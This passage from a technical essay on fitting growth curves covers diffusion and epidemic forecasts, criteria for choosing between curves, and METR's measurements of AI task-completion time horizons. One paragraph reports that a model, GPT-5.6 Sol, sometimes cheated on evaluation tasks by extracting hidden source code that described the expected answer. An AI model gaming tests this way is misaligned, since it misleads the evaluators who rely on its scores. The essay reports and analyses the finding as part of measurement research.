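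Fitted ceilings can still be useful. Meade and Islam concluded in *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* that forecasts using a fixed ceiling estimated from the data are hard to beat. They also recommended judging a diffusion model by its short-term forecasts. A ceiling that is 20% too low adds little error to next year's forecast if the series is still far below it, but a forecast for decades ahead can fail completely, as the solar forecasts did.

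### Turning points in epidemics

Epidemics provide a faster test, because a slowdown can lead to a peak within weeks. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted a model of infection and lockdown to the number of active COVID-19 cases in Spain from 1 to 29 March 2020. In the model, people enter and leave confinement at constant rates. If few enough people leave confinement, cases peak and decline. Otherwise growth slows but continues until the virus runs out of people to infect.

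Spain had closed its schools on 11 March, and by the end of the month growth in cases was clearly slowing. The model fitted the data well but gave only a 26% probability that the existing measures would bring cases to a peak. Its 95% forecast band ranged from cases levelling off, near one edge, to continued exponential growth at a lower rate, near the other.

Their middle parameter estimates show how much a series can slow without approaching a plateau. Before the lockdown, modelled cases grow by about 40% a day, doubling in less than two days. As confinement takes effect, the growth rate falls towards 2.2% a day, a doubling time of about a month. The growth rate has then fallen by about 95%, but cases are still not approaching a peak.

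A logistic or Gompertz curve fitted to the same bend would forecast a plateau, because both curves can slow down only by approaching one. Castro and colleagues criticize such curves for this, and the curves also cannot reproduce the months when new cases in Spain stayed roughly constant. The same criticism applies when these curves are fitted to the growth of a technology or an economy that moves from fast to slower exponential growth.

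Active cases peaked around 18 April. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because an outcome with a 26% probability is not very surprising. The forecast also assumed that the earlier measures would continue unchanged, but Spain closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, just after the data ended.

To see whether better data would have helped, Castro and colleagues simulated an epidemic with no measurement error, using the middle estimates from Spain. The simulated epidemic was not going to peak, and the fit gave only a 3% probability that it would. The forecasts of future case numbers still spread widely, so even with perfect data, the epidemic's direction was nearly certain but its size was not. Their method still assumed that observations scatter around the curve, which probably accounts for some of the spread.

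Even after the peak, with data to 9 May, the estimated date when Spain would have fewer than 1,000 active cases ranged over about three months, centred on the end of October. Actual cases tended to depart from the most likely forecast after about two weeks.

The 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto suggests how quickly estimates of a ceiling can settle once growth has started to slow. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fitted a flexible S-curve to the outbreak's second phase, which reached its inflection point on 24 May.

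| Data up to | Estimated maximum number of cases | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May | 223 | 200–247 |
| 29 May | 271 | 241–302 |
| 31 May | 253 | 244–261 |
| 6 June | 249 | 247–250 |

The 25 May estimate was about 10% lower than the 6 June estimate, and its range narrowly missed the later figure. The 29 May estimate was too high. The inflection point became detectable only on 31 May, a week after it had passed, and two earlier turning points in the outbreak took five and ten days to detect.

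*Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* reports much the same for the 2015–2016 Zika outbreak in Brazil, where the estimated final size stabilized once the data went slightly past the turning point. The estimates converged sooner when the turning point was fixed in advance from other knowledge, such as the seasonal decline in mosquitoes from May. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, the same share of the curve that Debecker and Modis's rule requires.

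## Comparing fitted curves and the errors that mislead

When several curves fit the same observations closely, an analyst needs a rule for choosing between them. Most rules start from the gaps between each curve and the observations. The scale of measurement affects both the size of those gaps and whether growth counts as steady or accelerating.

### Scales of measurement

Suppose that every year a company doubles the text it uses to train a translation program, and that each doubling lets the program correctly translate another 10% of a fixed set of test sentences.

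| Year | Training text (millions of sentences) | Logarithm of text (base 2) | Test sentences correct | Test sentences per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 20% | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 40% | 1.67 |
| 6 | 64 | 6 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 256 | 8 | 80% | 5 |
| 9 | 512 | 9 | 90% | 10 |

The amount of text grows exponentially, so its logarithm rises in a straight line, by 1 every year. The number of sentences per mistake is 10 divided by (10 − the logarithm), which is a hyperbolic curve with B = 1 and a singularity in year 10. Every column puts the years in the same order, so any of them can show that the program is improving. But the columns lead to three different conclusions about whether the improvement is accelerating.

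The singularity in year 10 means only that the program translates every test sentence correctly, which makes the number of sentences per mistake infinite. A harder test would give a finite number.

Some rescalings don't change the sign of B. Switching from kilograms to pounds leaves every growth rate unchanged, and raising a quantity to a positive power p multiplies its growth rate by p and divides B by p. Philippon's productivity data had a B of −1 or −0.7 for this second reason, depending on how technology entered the production function. Taking logarithms or converting to sentences per mistake can change the sign of B.

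An analyst therefore needs a reason from outside the curve to use one scale rather than another before saying whether B is positive. Physical units provide such a reason, since eight billion people are twice as many as four billion. Inflation-adjusted money and effort measured in hours do too.

Even these units can change their meaning over time. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, say that finding constant units is a problem throughout technological forecasting. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is one of the more constant units, but making electricity cleaner and safer has also made it more expensive. A television set is a poor unit because televisions have improved so much in quality.

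Test scores have no comparable anchor. A candidate who scores zero failed these particular questions but may still have some ability. Equal steps in score may not be equal steps in ability. If many questions are about equally difficult, scores jump when candidates reach that level and then barely move until they can answer harder questions.

The date when a series passes a given level doesn't depend on the scale. The program reaches 90% correct in year 9, which is also when it reaches 10 sentences per mistake. So an analyst with an arbitrary scale can still forecast when a score will reach a certain level and check whether the forecast was early or late.

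### Levels or logarithms

Curve fitting usually minimises the sum of squared errors. Even when a quantity has a well-defined scale, the analyst must choose between measuring errors in its level and in its logarithm. An error of 10 counts equally at level 20 and level 300 when measured in levels, but counts far more at level 20 when measured in logarithms, because it is 50% of that level.

The next table shows a made-up series and two curves fitted to it. One is a hyperbola with B = 1, fitted in levels, and the other is an exponential, fitted in logarithms. Each curve has two adjustable parameters.

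| Year | Observed | Hyperbola, fitted in levels | Exponential, fitted in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 24 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 29 | 19 |
| 2 | 30 | 38 | 36 |
| 3 | 60 | 53 | 66 |
| 4 | 100 | 91 | 122 |
| 5 | 300 | 301 | 227 |

If the analyst fits both curves in levels, the hyperbola has the smaller total squared error, about 420 compared with 870 for the exponential curve. Fitting both in logarithms reverses the ranking, with 0.18 for the exponential curve and 0.41 for the hyperbola. The hyperbola fitted in levels is twice as high as the first observation but almost exactly matches the last. For year 6, the exponential curve fitted in logarithms gives about 420, while the hyperbola fitted in levels has already become infinite.

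Whether to fit a curve to the logarithms of the data or to the raw values depends on the errors in the data. Logarithms suit errors that are a roughly constant percentage of the value, as in most estimates of population and output. Raw values suit errors of constant absolute size, as with a scale accurate to the nearest gram at any weight.

### Scoring the fit

R² is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors around the curve to the sum of squared deviations of the observations from their mean. It is high for almost any rising series. It also never falls when a curve gains a parameter, so it is a poor way to compare curves of different complexity.

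The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty for parameters. For least-squares fits it is

AIC = N·ln(mean squared error) + 2k

where N is the number of observations and k is the number of parameters. Lower is better, and the aim is to estimate which curve would better predict new data from the same source. With 20 observations, adding the feedback exponent B to an exponential curve lowers the AIC only if it cuts the mean squared error by at least 10%. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces the penalty of 2 per parameter with ln N, which is about 3 for 20 observations, and the required cut rises to 14%.

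A difference of d in AIC corresponds to odds of about e^(d/2) in favour of the curve with the lower AIC. A difference of 10 is strong evidence, at about 150 to 1, while a difference of 1 is very weak evidence.

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, used these scores to argue that AI development will level off. They fitted several curves to 60 observations of the cumulative number of well-known AI systems between 1950 and 2023. They preferred the sum of three logistic waves. They also fitted the log-periodic power law that Filimonov and colleagues used for financial bubbles, an oscillating curve that accelerates towards a critical date.

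| Curve | R² | AIC | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three logistic waves | 0.9996 | 168.6 | 3% |
| Log-periodic power law | 0.9995 | 168.9 | 15% |
| One logistic curve | 0.985 | 371.1 | 50% |
| Exponential | 0.945 | 443.7 | 35% |
| Polynomial | 0.923 | 467.9 | 122% |

Jin and colleagues took the exponential curve's low rank as a strong refutation of continued exponential growth. But they fitted the curves to untransformed totals, so the large recent values dominated the fit. The exponential curve has a lower average percentage error than the single logistic curve.

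The top two curves are almost tied on AIC, although the three waves imply a plateau and the log-periodic power law implies a critical date. The difference of 0.3 gives odds of about 1.2 to 1. With 60 observations, BIC penalizes each parameter by 4.1 points. The three waves need at least nine parameters and the log-periodic power law usually has seven, so BIC would put the log-periodic power law ahead by about 4 points. The three waves have a much smaller percentage error, however, so they describe the early decades better.

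AIC values from fits in levels and in logarithms can't be compared directly. Adding twice the sum of the logarithms of the observations to the logarithmic AIC makes them comparable. After this adjustment, the AIC values for the hyperbola in levels and the exponential curve in logarithms differ by less than 0.1 in the made-up series. Six observations cannot distinguish accelerating growth with constant absolute errors from steady growth with constant percentage errors.

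Short series also need a stronger penalty for parameters, so the corrected version, AICc, adds 2k(k + 1)/(N − k − 1). *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) used it to compare growth curves for humanoid robots. The curves all start at 10,000 robots in 2025 and reach a billion in 2050. The exponential curve typically misses the 12 data points by a factor of seven. Its AICc is 90 higher than that of the best curve, a more flexible law that typically misses by 3%. As the paper acknowledges, the intermediate points follow a single scenario from the bank Morgan Stanley and are not independent observations. The comparison therefore shows which curve best fits that scenario but cannot test the scenario itself.

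### Is the lead larger than chance?

AIC ranks curves even when the difference in their scores is no larger than chance would produce. When one curve is a special case of another, a likelihood-ratio test can check whether the extra parameter improves the fit by more than chance would. For example, exponential growth is logistic growth with an infinite ceiling. Two curves are non-nested when neither is a special case of the other, as with exponential growth and hyperbolic growth with B fixed at 1.

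The econometrician Quang Vuong published a test for such pairs in 1989. For each observation, the analyst subtracts the logarithm of its likelihood under one curve from the logarithm of its likelihood under the other. The test statistic is

√N × (average difference) / (standard deviation of the differences)

Vuong's statistic is unlikely to fall beyond about ±1.96 if the two curves are equally close to the truth. In the made-up series, fitted in logarithms, the exponential curve's AIC is 4.9 points lower than the hyperbola's, which corresponds to odds of more than 10 to 1 in its favour. But Vuong's statistic is only about 1.3, because the hyperbola fits better in years 2 and 5. The 1.96 threshold is also unreliable with so few observations.

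Leave-one-out scoring tests a curve on observations that were not used to fit it. The analyst removes one observation, refits the curve, calculates the probability that the new fit gives to the missing value, and repeats this for every observation. The predictive score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The score is good at detecting a curve that follows random fluctuations, but it is a weak test of forecasting because the missing value usually has known values on both sides. If a series stood at 40 in 2014 and 50 in 2016, almost any smooth curve will put 2015 near 45.

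### Forecasts from past dates

In an expanding-window test, the analyst fits each curve to the observations up to some date, forecasts the later ones, then moves the date forward and repeats. Each curve's average miss is its out-of-sample error.

In the made-up series, an exponential curve fitted in logarithms to years 0 to 4 forecasts 167 for year 5, when the actual value was 300. The hyperbola has no finite forecast for that year because its singularity falls before year 5, whether the analyst fits it in levels or logarithms. The exponential curve therefore does better on the year-5 value, but the hyperbola fitted in logarithms is closer on the date the series reaches 300. It is about 0.6 years early, while the exponential curve is about 1.1 years late. An analyst should therefore decide how to score a singularity before running the test.

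Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran the best-known test of this kind. They collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, in series of 10 to 39 years. They then tested six laws:

| Law | What determines the cost of a unit |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
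| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production one year earlier |
| Goddard | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production |
| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time |

Under Moore's law in this general form, cost falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's, it falls as a power of everything produced so far.

The Nordhaus model fitted past data well but made such large and inconsistent errors on later data that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. They saw this as a sign of overfitting, in which a flexible model fits random variation in the past data. Among the other five models, Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's law did worse on short-range forecasts. The Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen model did worse on long-range forecasts, probably because of its extra parameter.

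For all five laws, the square root of the error, measured in logarithms, grew by about 0.025 for each additional year of the forecast. In the forecast for residential solar electricity, the uncertainty widened from a 4-fold range for 2020 (3 to 12 cents per kilowatt-hour) to a 27-fold range for 2030 (0.4 to 11 cents).

Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. One reason is that production had usually grown exponentially, which makes any power of cumulative production an exponential function of time too. Wright's and Moore's laws then make nearly the same forecasts, even though production drives progress only in Wright's. The database had too few technologies with irregular production growth to tell the two laws apart. Analysts face the same problem when they try to separate the effect of research effort from the effect of time, if effort has grown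 at a steady rate.

In *Technological Forecasting* (1998), Meade and Islam divided 29 growth-curve models from the literature into three classes by when the inflection point comes. They chose between models by how well each fitted the data and how stable it was. On simulated series, the right class was easier to identify than the best model, so they combined the forecasts of several models. The combined forecast tended to be more accurate than the individual ones.

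Combining forecasts works because their errors partly cancel. If one curve forecasts 80, another forecasts 130 and the actual value is 100, the average of 105 is closer than either. But the average of a plateau and a curve that has passed its singularity is infinite, and even before that date the average may be unlikely under both curves. When the candidates disagree about whether growth will level off or accelerate, giving each outcome a probability is more useful than averaging. Classifying models by their inflection points also helps little when growth has no inflection point.

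Lee, Lu and Horng (1992), in *Technological forecasting with nonlinear models*, used the data to make more of these choices. They fitted S-curves directly to the share of users that a technology had reached, using a power transformation and allowing for correlated errors. The transformation covers a range of scales that includes levels and logarithms, so the analyst doesn't have to pick one of the two in advance. They recommended choosing between this approach and conventional ones by a form of cross-validation, which scores models on observations left out of the fit.

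### Errors that persist

All the formulas above treat the error in each observation as independent of the last. In most growth series they are related, because a factory that closes this year is still closed next year. Farmer and Lafond compared two ways of adding errors to an exponential trend:

ln y_t = a + μ·t + e_t

ln y_t = ln y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here μ is the average growth rate, and e and n are random errors. In the first equation, an error affects only one year, and the series then returns to its trend. The second is a random walk with drift, in which every error shifts all later values.

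The difference between the two equations greatly affects how certain a fit looks. Suppose an analyst has 20 yearly observations. Under the first equation, with errors of 5%, the standard error of the growth rate is about 0.2 percentage points, and a forecast ten years ahead has a typical error of 6%. Under the second, with yearly shocks of 5%, those figures rise to 1.1 points and 20%.

Farmer and Lafond derived the size of the forecast error for the random walk. Apart from a correction for short samples, its variance is

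K²·(τ + τ²/m)

where K is here the typical size of a yearly shock, not a ceiling, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past changes used to estimate the growth rate. The τ comes from new shocks and the τ²/m from error in the estimated growth rate. With only five past changes and a forecast ten years ahead, the uncertain growth rate contributes twice as much to the variance as all the future shocks.

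They tested the formula with 6,391 forecasts of technology costs, made from past dates for up to 20 years ahead. A version that allowed for some correlation between successive shocks described the errors well. The random walk also forecast better on average than a fitted trend line, especially at short range. Part of the correlation may come from how the data are compiled, since averaging a random walk over each year makes successive changes look related even when the underlying shocks are not.

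Shocks with lasting effects can also look like curvature. A random walk often stays above its trend for years and then below it, and a smooth curve with an extra parameter can fit these runs closely. A test that assumes independent errors will then indicate acceleration or saturation in a series that has neither. More years of data make this false result more likely, because the runs get longer as the series does.

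The scores of Jin and colleagues have this weakness because their series is cumulative, so an unusually productive year raises every later total. As a rough guide, when estimating an average, N observations whose neighbouring errors have a correlation of r give about as much information as N·(1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. With r = 0.8, 60 observations are equivalent to fewer than seven independent ones.

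### Tests for explosive growth

Economists call a series with lasting shocks a unit-root process, because last period's value enters the equation with a coefficient of exactly 1. Shocks fade if the coefficient is below 1 and grow if it is above 1, in which case the root is called explosive. Researchers test for explosive roots mainly to detect bubbles in asset prices.

For growth data, the useful form of the test works in logarithms:

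ln y_t − ln y_(t−1) = c + φ·ln y_(t−1) + error

The left-hand side is the growth rate, and φ is the rate at which it changes with the logarithm of the level. If φ is zero, growth is exponential and shocks are lasting. If φ is negative, the growth rate falls as the logarithm of the level rises, which gives a Gompertz curve with a ceiling K, where ln K = −c/φ. If φ is positive, growth is superexponential.

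Peter Phillips and other econometricians developed a version that repeats the regression over expanding windows and takes the largest test statistic, which helps detect a burst of explosive growth followed by a crash. The threshold has to come from simulations, because ordinary tables are wrong for series with lasting shocks and searching many windows raises the chance of a false alarm. In short series, the estimate of φ tends to be too low, which makes exponential growth look like an approach to a ceiling.

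Unlike a simple comparison of curves, these tests allow for lasting shocks. They don't estimate a singularity date, because with a positive φ the logarithm grows exponentially and the series accelerates without ever becoming infinite. If the analyst applies the tests to levels instead of logarithms, steady growth of 3% a year counts as explosive because its coefficient is 1.03.

### Breaks that look like feedback

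A structural break can produce the same upward bend as feedback. If a series grows at 5% a year for 20 years and then at 15% a year for 10, its typical level is 3.5 times as high in the later period and its growth rate is three times as high. A line through the two periods on a logarithmic plot of growth rate against level has a slope of ln(3)/ln(3.5), so B appears to be about 0.88. The implied singularity is less than eight years after the last observation, even though the growth rate has been constant for a decade. Hanson's growth phases are the same idea applied to the world economy.

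The growth rate within each period distinguishes the two cases. If B really were 0.88, the rate should have risen almost fourfold during the last ten years, as the series went from 2.7 to 12.2. With a break, it would have stayed at 15%.

When the date of a possible break is known beforehand, the analyst can test whether using separate growth averages before and after it, rather than one for the whole series, reduces the squared errors by more than chance would. The test uses the F statistic, whose usual threshold in large samples is about 3.8. If the analyst instead tries every date and keeps the best one, the threshold rises to about 8.7, because the best of many dates is likely to reduce the errors noticeably even if nothing changed. Both thresholds assume that errors in the growth rates are unrelated to each other.

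The search normally leaves out the first and last 15% of the observations, because a break there would leave too little data on one side. So in a series of 20 yearly growth rates, it can't find a break in the last three years, which are often the years that prompted the question.

Smaller breaks take longer records to detect. If growth varies randomly by 5 percentage points a year, ten years of data on each side of the break are enough to detect a change from 5% to 15%. For a change from 5% to 8%, the analyst would need nearly 50 years on each side to expect an F statistic as high as 8.7.

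A significant break test also doesn't rule out smooth acceleration. A growth rate that rises gradually has a higher average later on, so the test will reject constant growth for a true hyperbola as well. The analyst has to score the two accounts against each other, counting every break date and every new growth rate as a parameter, because a series of straight lines with enough breaks can follow any curve.

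### Overlapping S-curves

A succession of technologies can accelerate overall even though each one levels off. If logistic waves arrive at equal intervals, each with a ceiling ten times as high as the last, their total grows roughly exponentially. If the gaps between them instead keep halving, from 20 years to 10, then 5, and so on, infinitely many waves fit into 40 years. The total then rises tenfold each time the remaining time halves, which is hyperbolic growth with B = 0.30.

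Jin and colleagues estimated three waves of AI systems, with ceilings of 15, 63 and 1,665 systems and midpoints around 1957, 1993 and 2024. They used these estimates to forecast that the current wave will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough, and concluded that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

The same estimates could also support continued growth. The ceiling rose by an average of 4% a year from the first wave to the second, and by about 10% a year from the second to the third. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, but they don't suggest that the sequence is slowing. A three-wave curve must level off after the third wave, so the plateau follows from the number of waves in the model. Jin and colleagues expect a fourth wave to begin quietly as the third levels off.

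The height of the third wave is also doubtful. Its estimated midpoint comes about a year after the data end, and logistic fits tend to put the midpoint there when growth has not yet slowed. Jin and colleagues also fitted curves to the cumulative number of AI research papers from 2008 to 2023, and describe this as cross-validation. The midpoint for all papers was again around 2024. But they did not hold back any later observations to test the forecast, and the two series ended in the same year, so both fits could have the same bias.

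Wagenvoort proposes a correction for such low ceilings. The method estimates the speed and random variation of the real series, simulates many series with the same speed and variation, and fits a curve to each. The true ceilings of the simulated series are known, so the average amount by which the fitted ceilings fall short shows how much to raise the original estimate. This can remove bias caused by noisy early data, but it still assumes a single S-curve.

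### Choosing the series and the dates

Even a fair comparison of curves can mislead if the analyst chose the data because of how they turned out. Suppose 20 technologies all improve by 10% a year in the long run, but chance shifts each one's measured average by about 2 percentage points. The fastest of the 20 will typically appear to improve by nearly 14% a year. An analyst who studies only that technology will overestimate its long-run rate of improvement.

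Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and petrol, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. This made sense for a study of improving technologies, but they based the selection on each technology's full record, including the years that the forecasts were supposed to predict. A forecaster partway through a record would not have known which technologies to leave out, so the measured errors apply to technologies that kept improving.

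Nagy and colleagues included every product they could find with at least ten consecutive years of cost and production data. That rule doesn't depend on the rate of improvement, but it still favours products that survived long enough for someone to record them.

Wagenvoort selected the 120 adoption series by excluding incomplete S-curves, removing outliers by hand, and dropping series that were highly correlated with others. It was sensible to drop the correlated series, since ten versions of the same history would otherwise count as ten confirmations. Removing outliers is riskier, because a technology that stalled or suddenly took off may be the best evidence of how often S-curve forecasts fail.

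The choice of dates can create a plateau or an acceleration from a single interruption. Take a series that normally grows by 10% a year but has one bad year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 100 | 110 | 121 | 85 | 117 | 161 | 177 | 195 |
| Growth since the previous year | – | 10% | 10% | −30% | 38% | 38% | 10% | 10% |

The underlying growth rate is 10% throughout. Growth still appears to accelerate in a record from year 0 to year 5, because it is much faster at the end than at the start. A record from year 3 to year 7 appears to show saturation, because growth falls from 38% to 10% as the level rises.

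The choice of start date had a large effect on Roodman's results for world output, and he reported results for several. Doing the same would help with shorter series, where moving the start by a year or two can change the result. Trying many start dates and reporting only the one with the clearest curve is a hidden search. It is like testing every possible break date without applying the higher threshold that such a search requires. An analyst can avoid this problem by fixing the series, dates and scoring rule before seeing the latest observations, provided those choices weren't prompted by a bend the analyst had already noticed.

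## Growth-curve tests on measures of AI capability

Test scores have no natural unit, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. Its chart of the results has become the best-known growth curve in AI, and researchers have fitted exponential, logistic and hyperbolic curves to the data.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR gives each AI model a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organization also pays professionals to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. For tasks without reliable times, it uses estimates. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. A two-hour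 horizon describes how hard the work is for people, not how long the model can run on its own.

To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. The curve is logistic in task length, not time, so its shape is not evidence about whether AI progress will level off.

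The same curve gives the horizon for an 80% success rate, h·(1/4)^(1/β), which is much shorter than h when β is small. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, so β was about 0.6.

METR estimates the trend with a second fit, a straight line through the logarithm of h plotted against release date for the models that set a new record. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope of the line. METR (2026) published a new version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January and compared the doubling times. The last column converts them to yearly growth.

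| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Yearly growth, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The doubling time shortens as the start date moves forward, which either superexponential growth or a single break around 2024 would produce. The new task suite also made the recent trend steeper without any new progress, because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

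METR's original March 2025 paper compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves and found that the exponential fitted best. METR rejects a logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing and because small changes in early data can move the fitted ceiling enormously. The second reason is good, but the first rules out only a nearby ceiling.

### Where the task suite runs out

The new suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which should take a person eight hours or more. METR had human times for only five of those 31, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. When it compared estimates with measured times on other tasks, it concluded that 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Estimates for the longest tasks are especially likely to be too high, because extreme values in noisy data are usually due in part to error.

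Opus 4.6 was close to the limit of what the suite could measure. No task is longer than 30 hours, and on the fitted curve the model would complete a 30-hour task about 37% of the time. The suite therefore has few tasks hard enough to estimate precisely the task length at which the model fails half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's confidence interval for that length as 5 to 66 hours, and warns that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

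The estimate also depends on the analysis. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's record. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower and moved its 50% point to longer tasks. Using only unpublished tasks reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes.

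A correction in March 2026 lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. This hardly affects the trend, because a 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, and the frontier horizon doubled about six times between GPT-4o (5 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes). But a test for acceleration depends on whether the last few points lie on the trend line or above it, so a factor-of-two error in one of them can change the result.

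Hours of human work are also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI changes with its length. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Frontier models crossed the 2 to 30 minute range between early 2023 and late 2024, so each doubling since then represents a larger improvement than a doubling within that range. If the time horizon kept doubling at the same pace throughout, that would imply that underlying ability had begun to improve faster.

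Cheating made later models harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model sometimes exploited faults in the test instead of doing the task, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR updated the measure again on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, says that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Performance was weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the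 results useful.

Horizons on a company's own work can also differ from those on a test suite. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon for research tasks inside OpenAI is far shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply, and that it grew much more slowly from June to October 2026. The METR trend, and any curve fitted to it, is therefore evidence only about well-specified tasks with a clear pass or fail.

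### A logistic curve with its midpoint in June 2025

The best-known attempt to find a plateau in METR's data is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026). The paper fitted a logistic curve to the horizons, in minutes, of the 15 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that had led the field on release. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was published. The average squared error was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

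These errors amount to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes, but they are not comparable. Ge and colleagues fitted the logistic curve by minimising squared errors in minutes, while METR fitted the exponential by minimising squared errors in log minutes. An exponential refitted in minutes would have an error below 340. The logistic curve also has three adjustable parameters, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they scored every curve on the data used to fit it.

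Measuring error in minutes gives most of the weight to the latest models. GPT-4's horizon was about 5 minutes on the old suite, but the logistic curve puts it at less than half a minute, by a rough reconstruction from the published horizons. The curve is too low by a factor of more than ten, yet this adds only about 2 to the average squared error. A typical error of 5 minutes is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the horizons. GPT-5's 95% interval, for example, ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

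The preprint puts forward a reason for expecting a plateau as well as a curve. Ge and colleagues think that AI capability is the product of separate technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. Gains from making models larger may have run down while gains from reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering, took over. They prove a theorem about a simplified version:

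f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, x is time, k is the number of technologies, and α, which must be at least 2, is the gap between their midpoints. The theorem's upper and lower limits for f imply roughly the following path.

| Period | Approximate size of f | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before time 0 | proportional to e^(k·x) | k |
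| From time 0 to the last midpoint | e^(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²) | k − x/α |
| After the last midpoint | between 1/4 and 1 | falls towards zero |

The growth rate of a product is the sum of its factors' growth rates, and a logistic curve's growth rate always falls. The growth rate of a product of logistic curves can therefore never rise, no matter how many curves there are or how they are spaced. The theorem can explain growth that looks exponential for a while and then levels off, but it cannot explain why METR's doubling times have shortened.

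Ge and colleagues fitted a more flexible model to the data. It multiplies a base capability by one plus a reasoning term, which is zero for AI models without reasoning, so the arrival of reasoning can speed up growth. In the fitted model, the base capability passes its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning passes its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's until early July 2026, then levels off because the model contains only two technologies. Ge and colleagues say that another breakthrough would change the result.

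There is some evidence against an early plateau in base capability. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models answer without writing out any reasoning, on 43 benchmarks. Models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and this horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. If base capability had stalled in late 2024, the trend should have slowed. However, this is an imperfect measure of base capability, because training a model to reason may also improve the answers it gives immediately.

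Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. The later version, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. It repeats the aim and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The fits support the claim that the forecasts are fragile much better than they support the claim in the title.

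### Checking the ceiling against later models

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, here 6 June 2025, so the ceiling can be estimated by doubling the horizon on that date. On the old suite, o3, released seven weeks earlier, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released nearly five weeks later, had a horizon of 109 minutes. Interpolating between them gives a horizon of about 103 minutes and a ceiling of about 205 minutes, or just under three and a half hours.

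In December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint, METR published a figure of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the old suite, about 40% above the ceiling. This was only weak evidence against the curve, because the 95% interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

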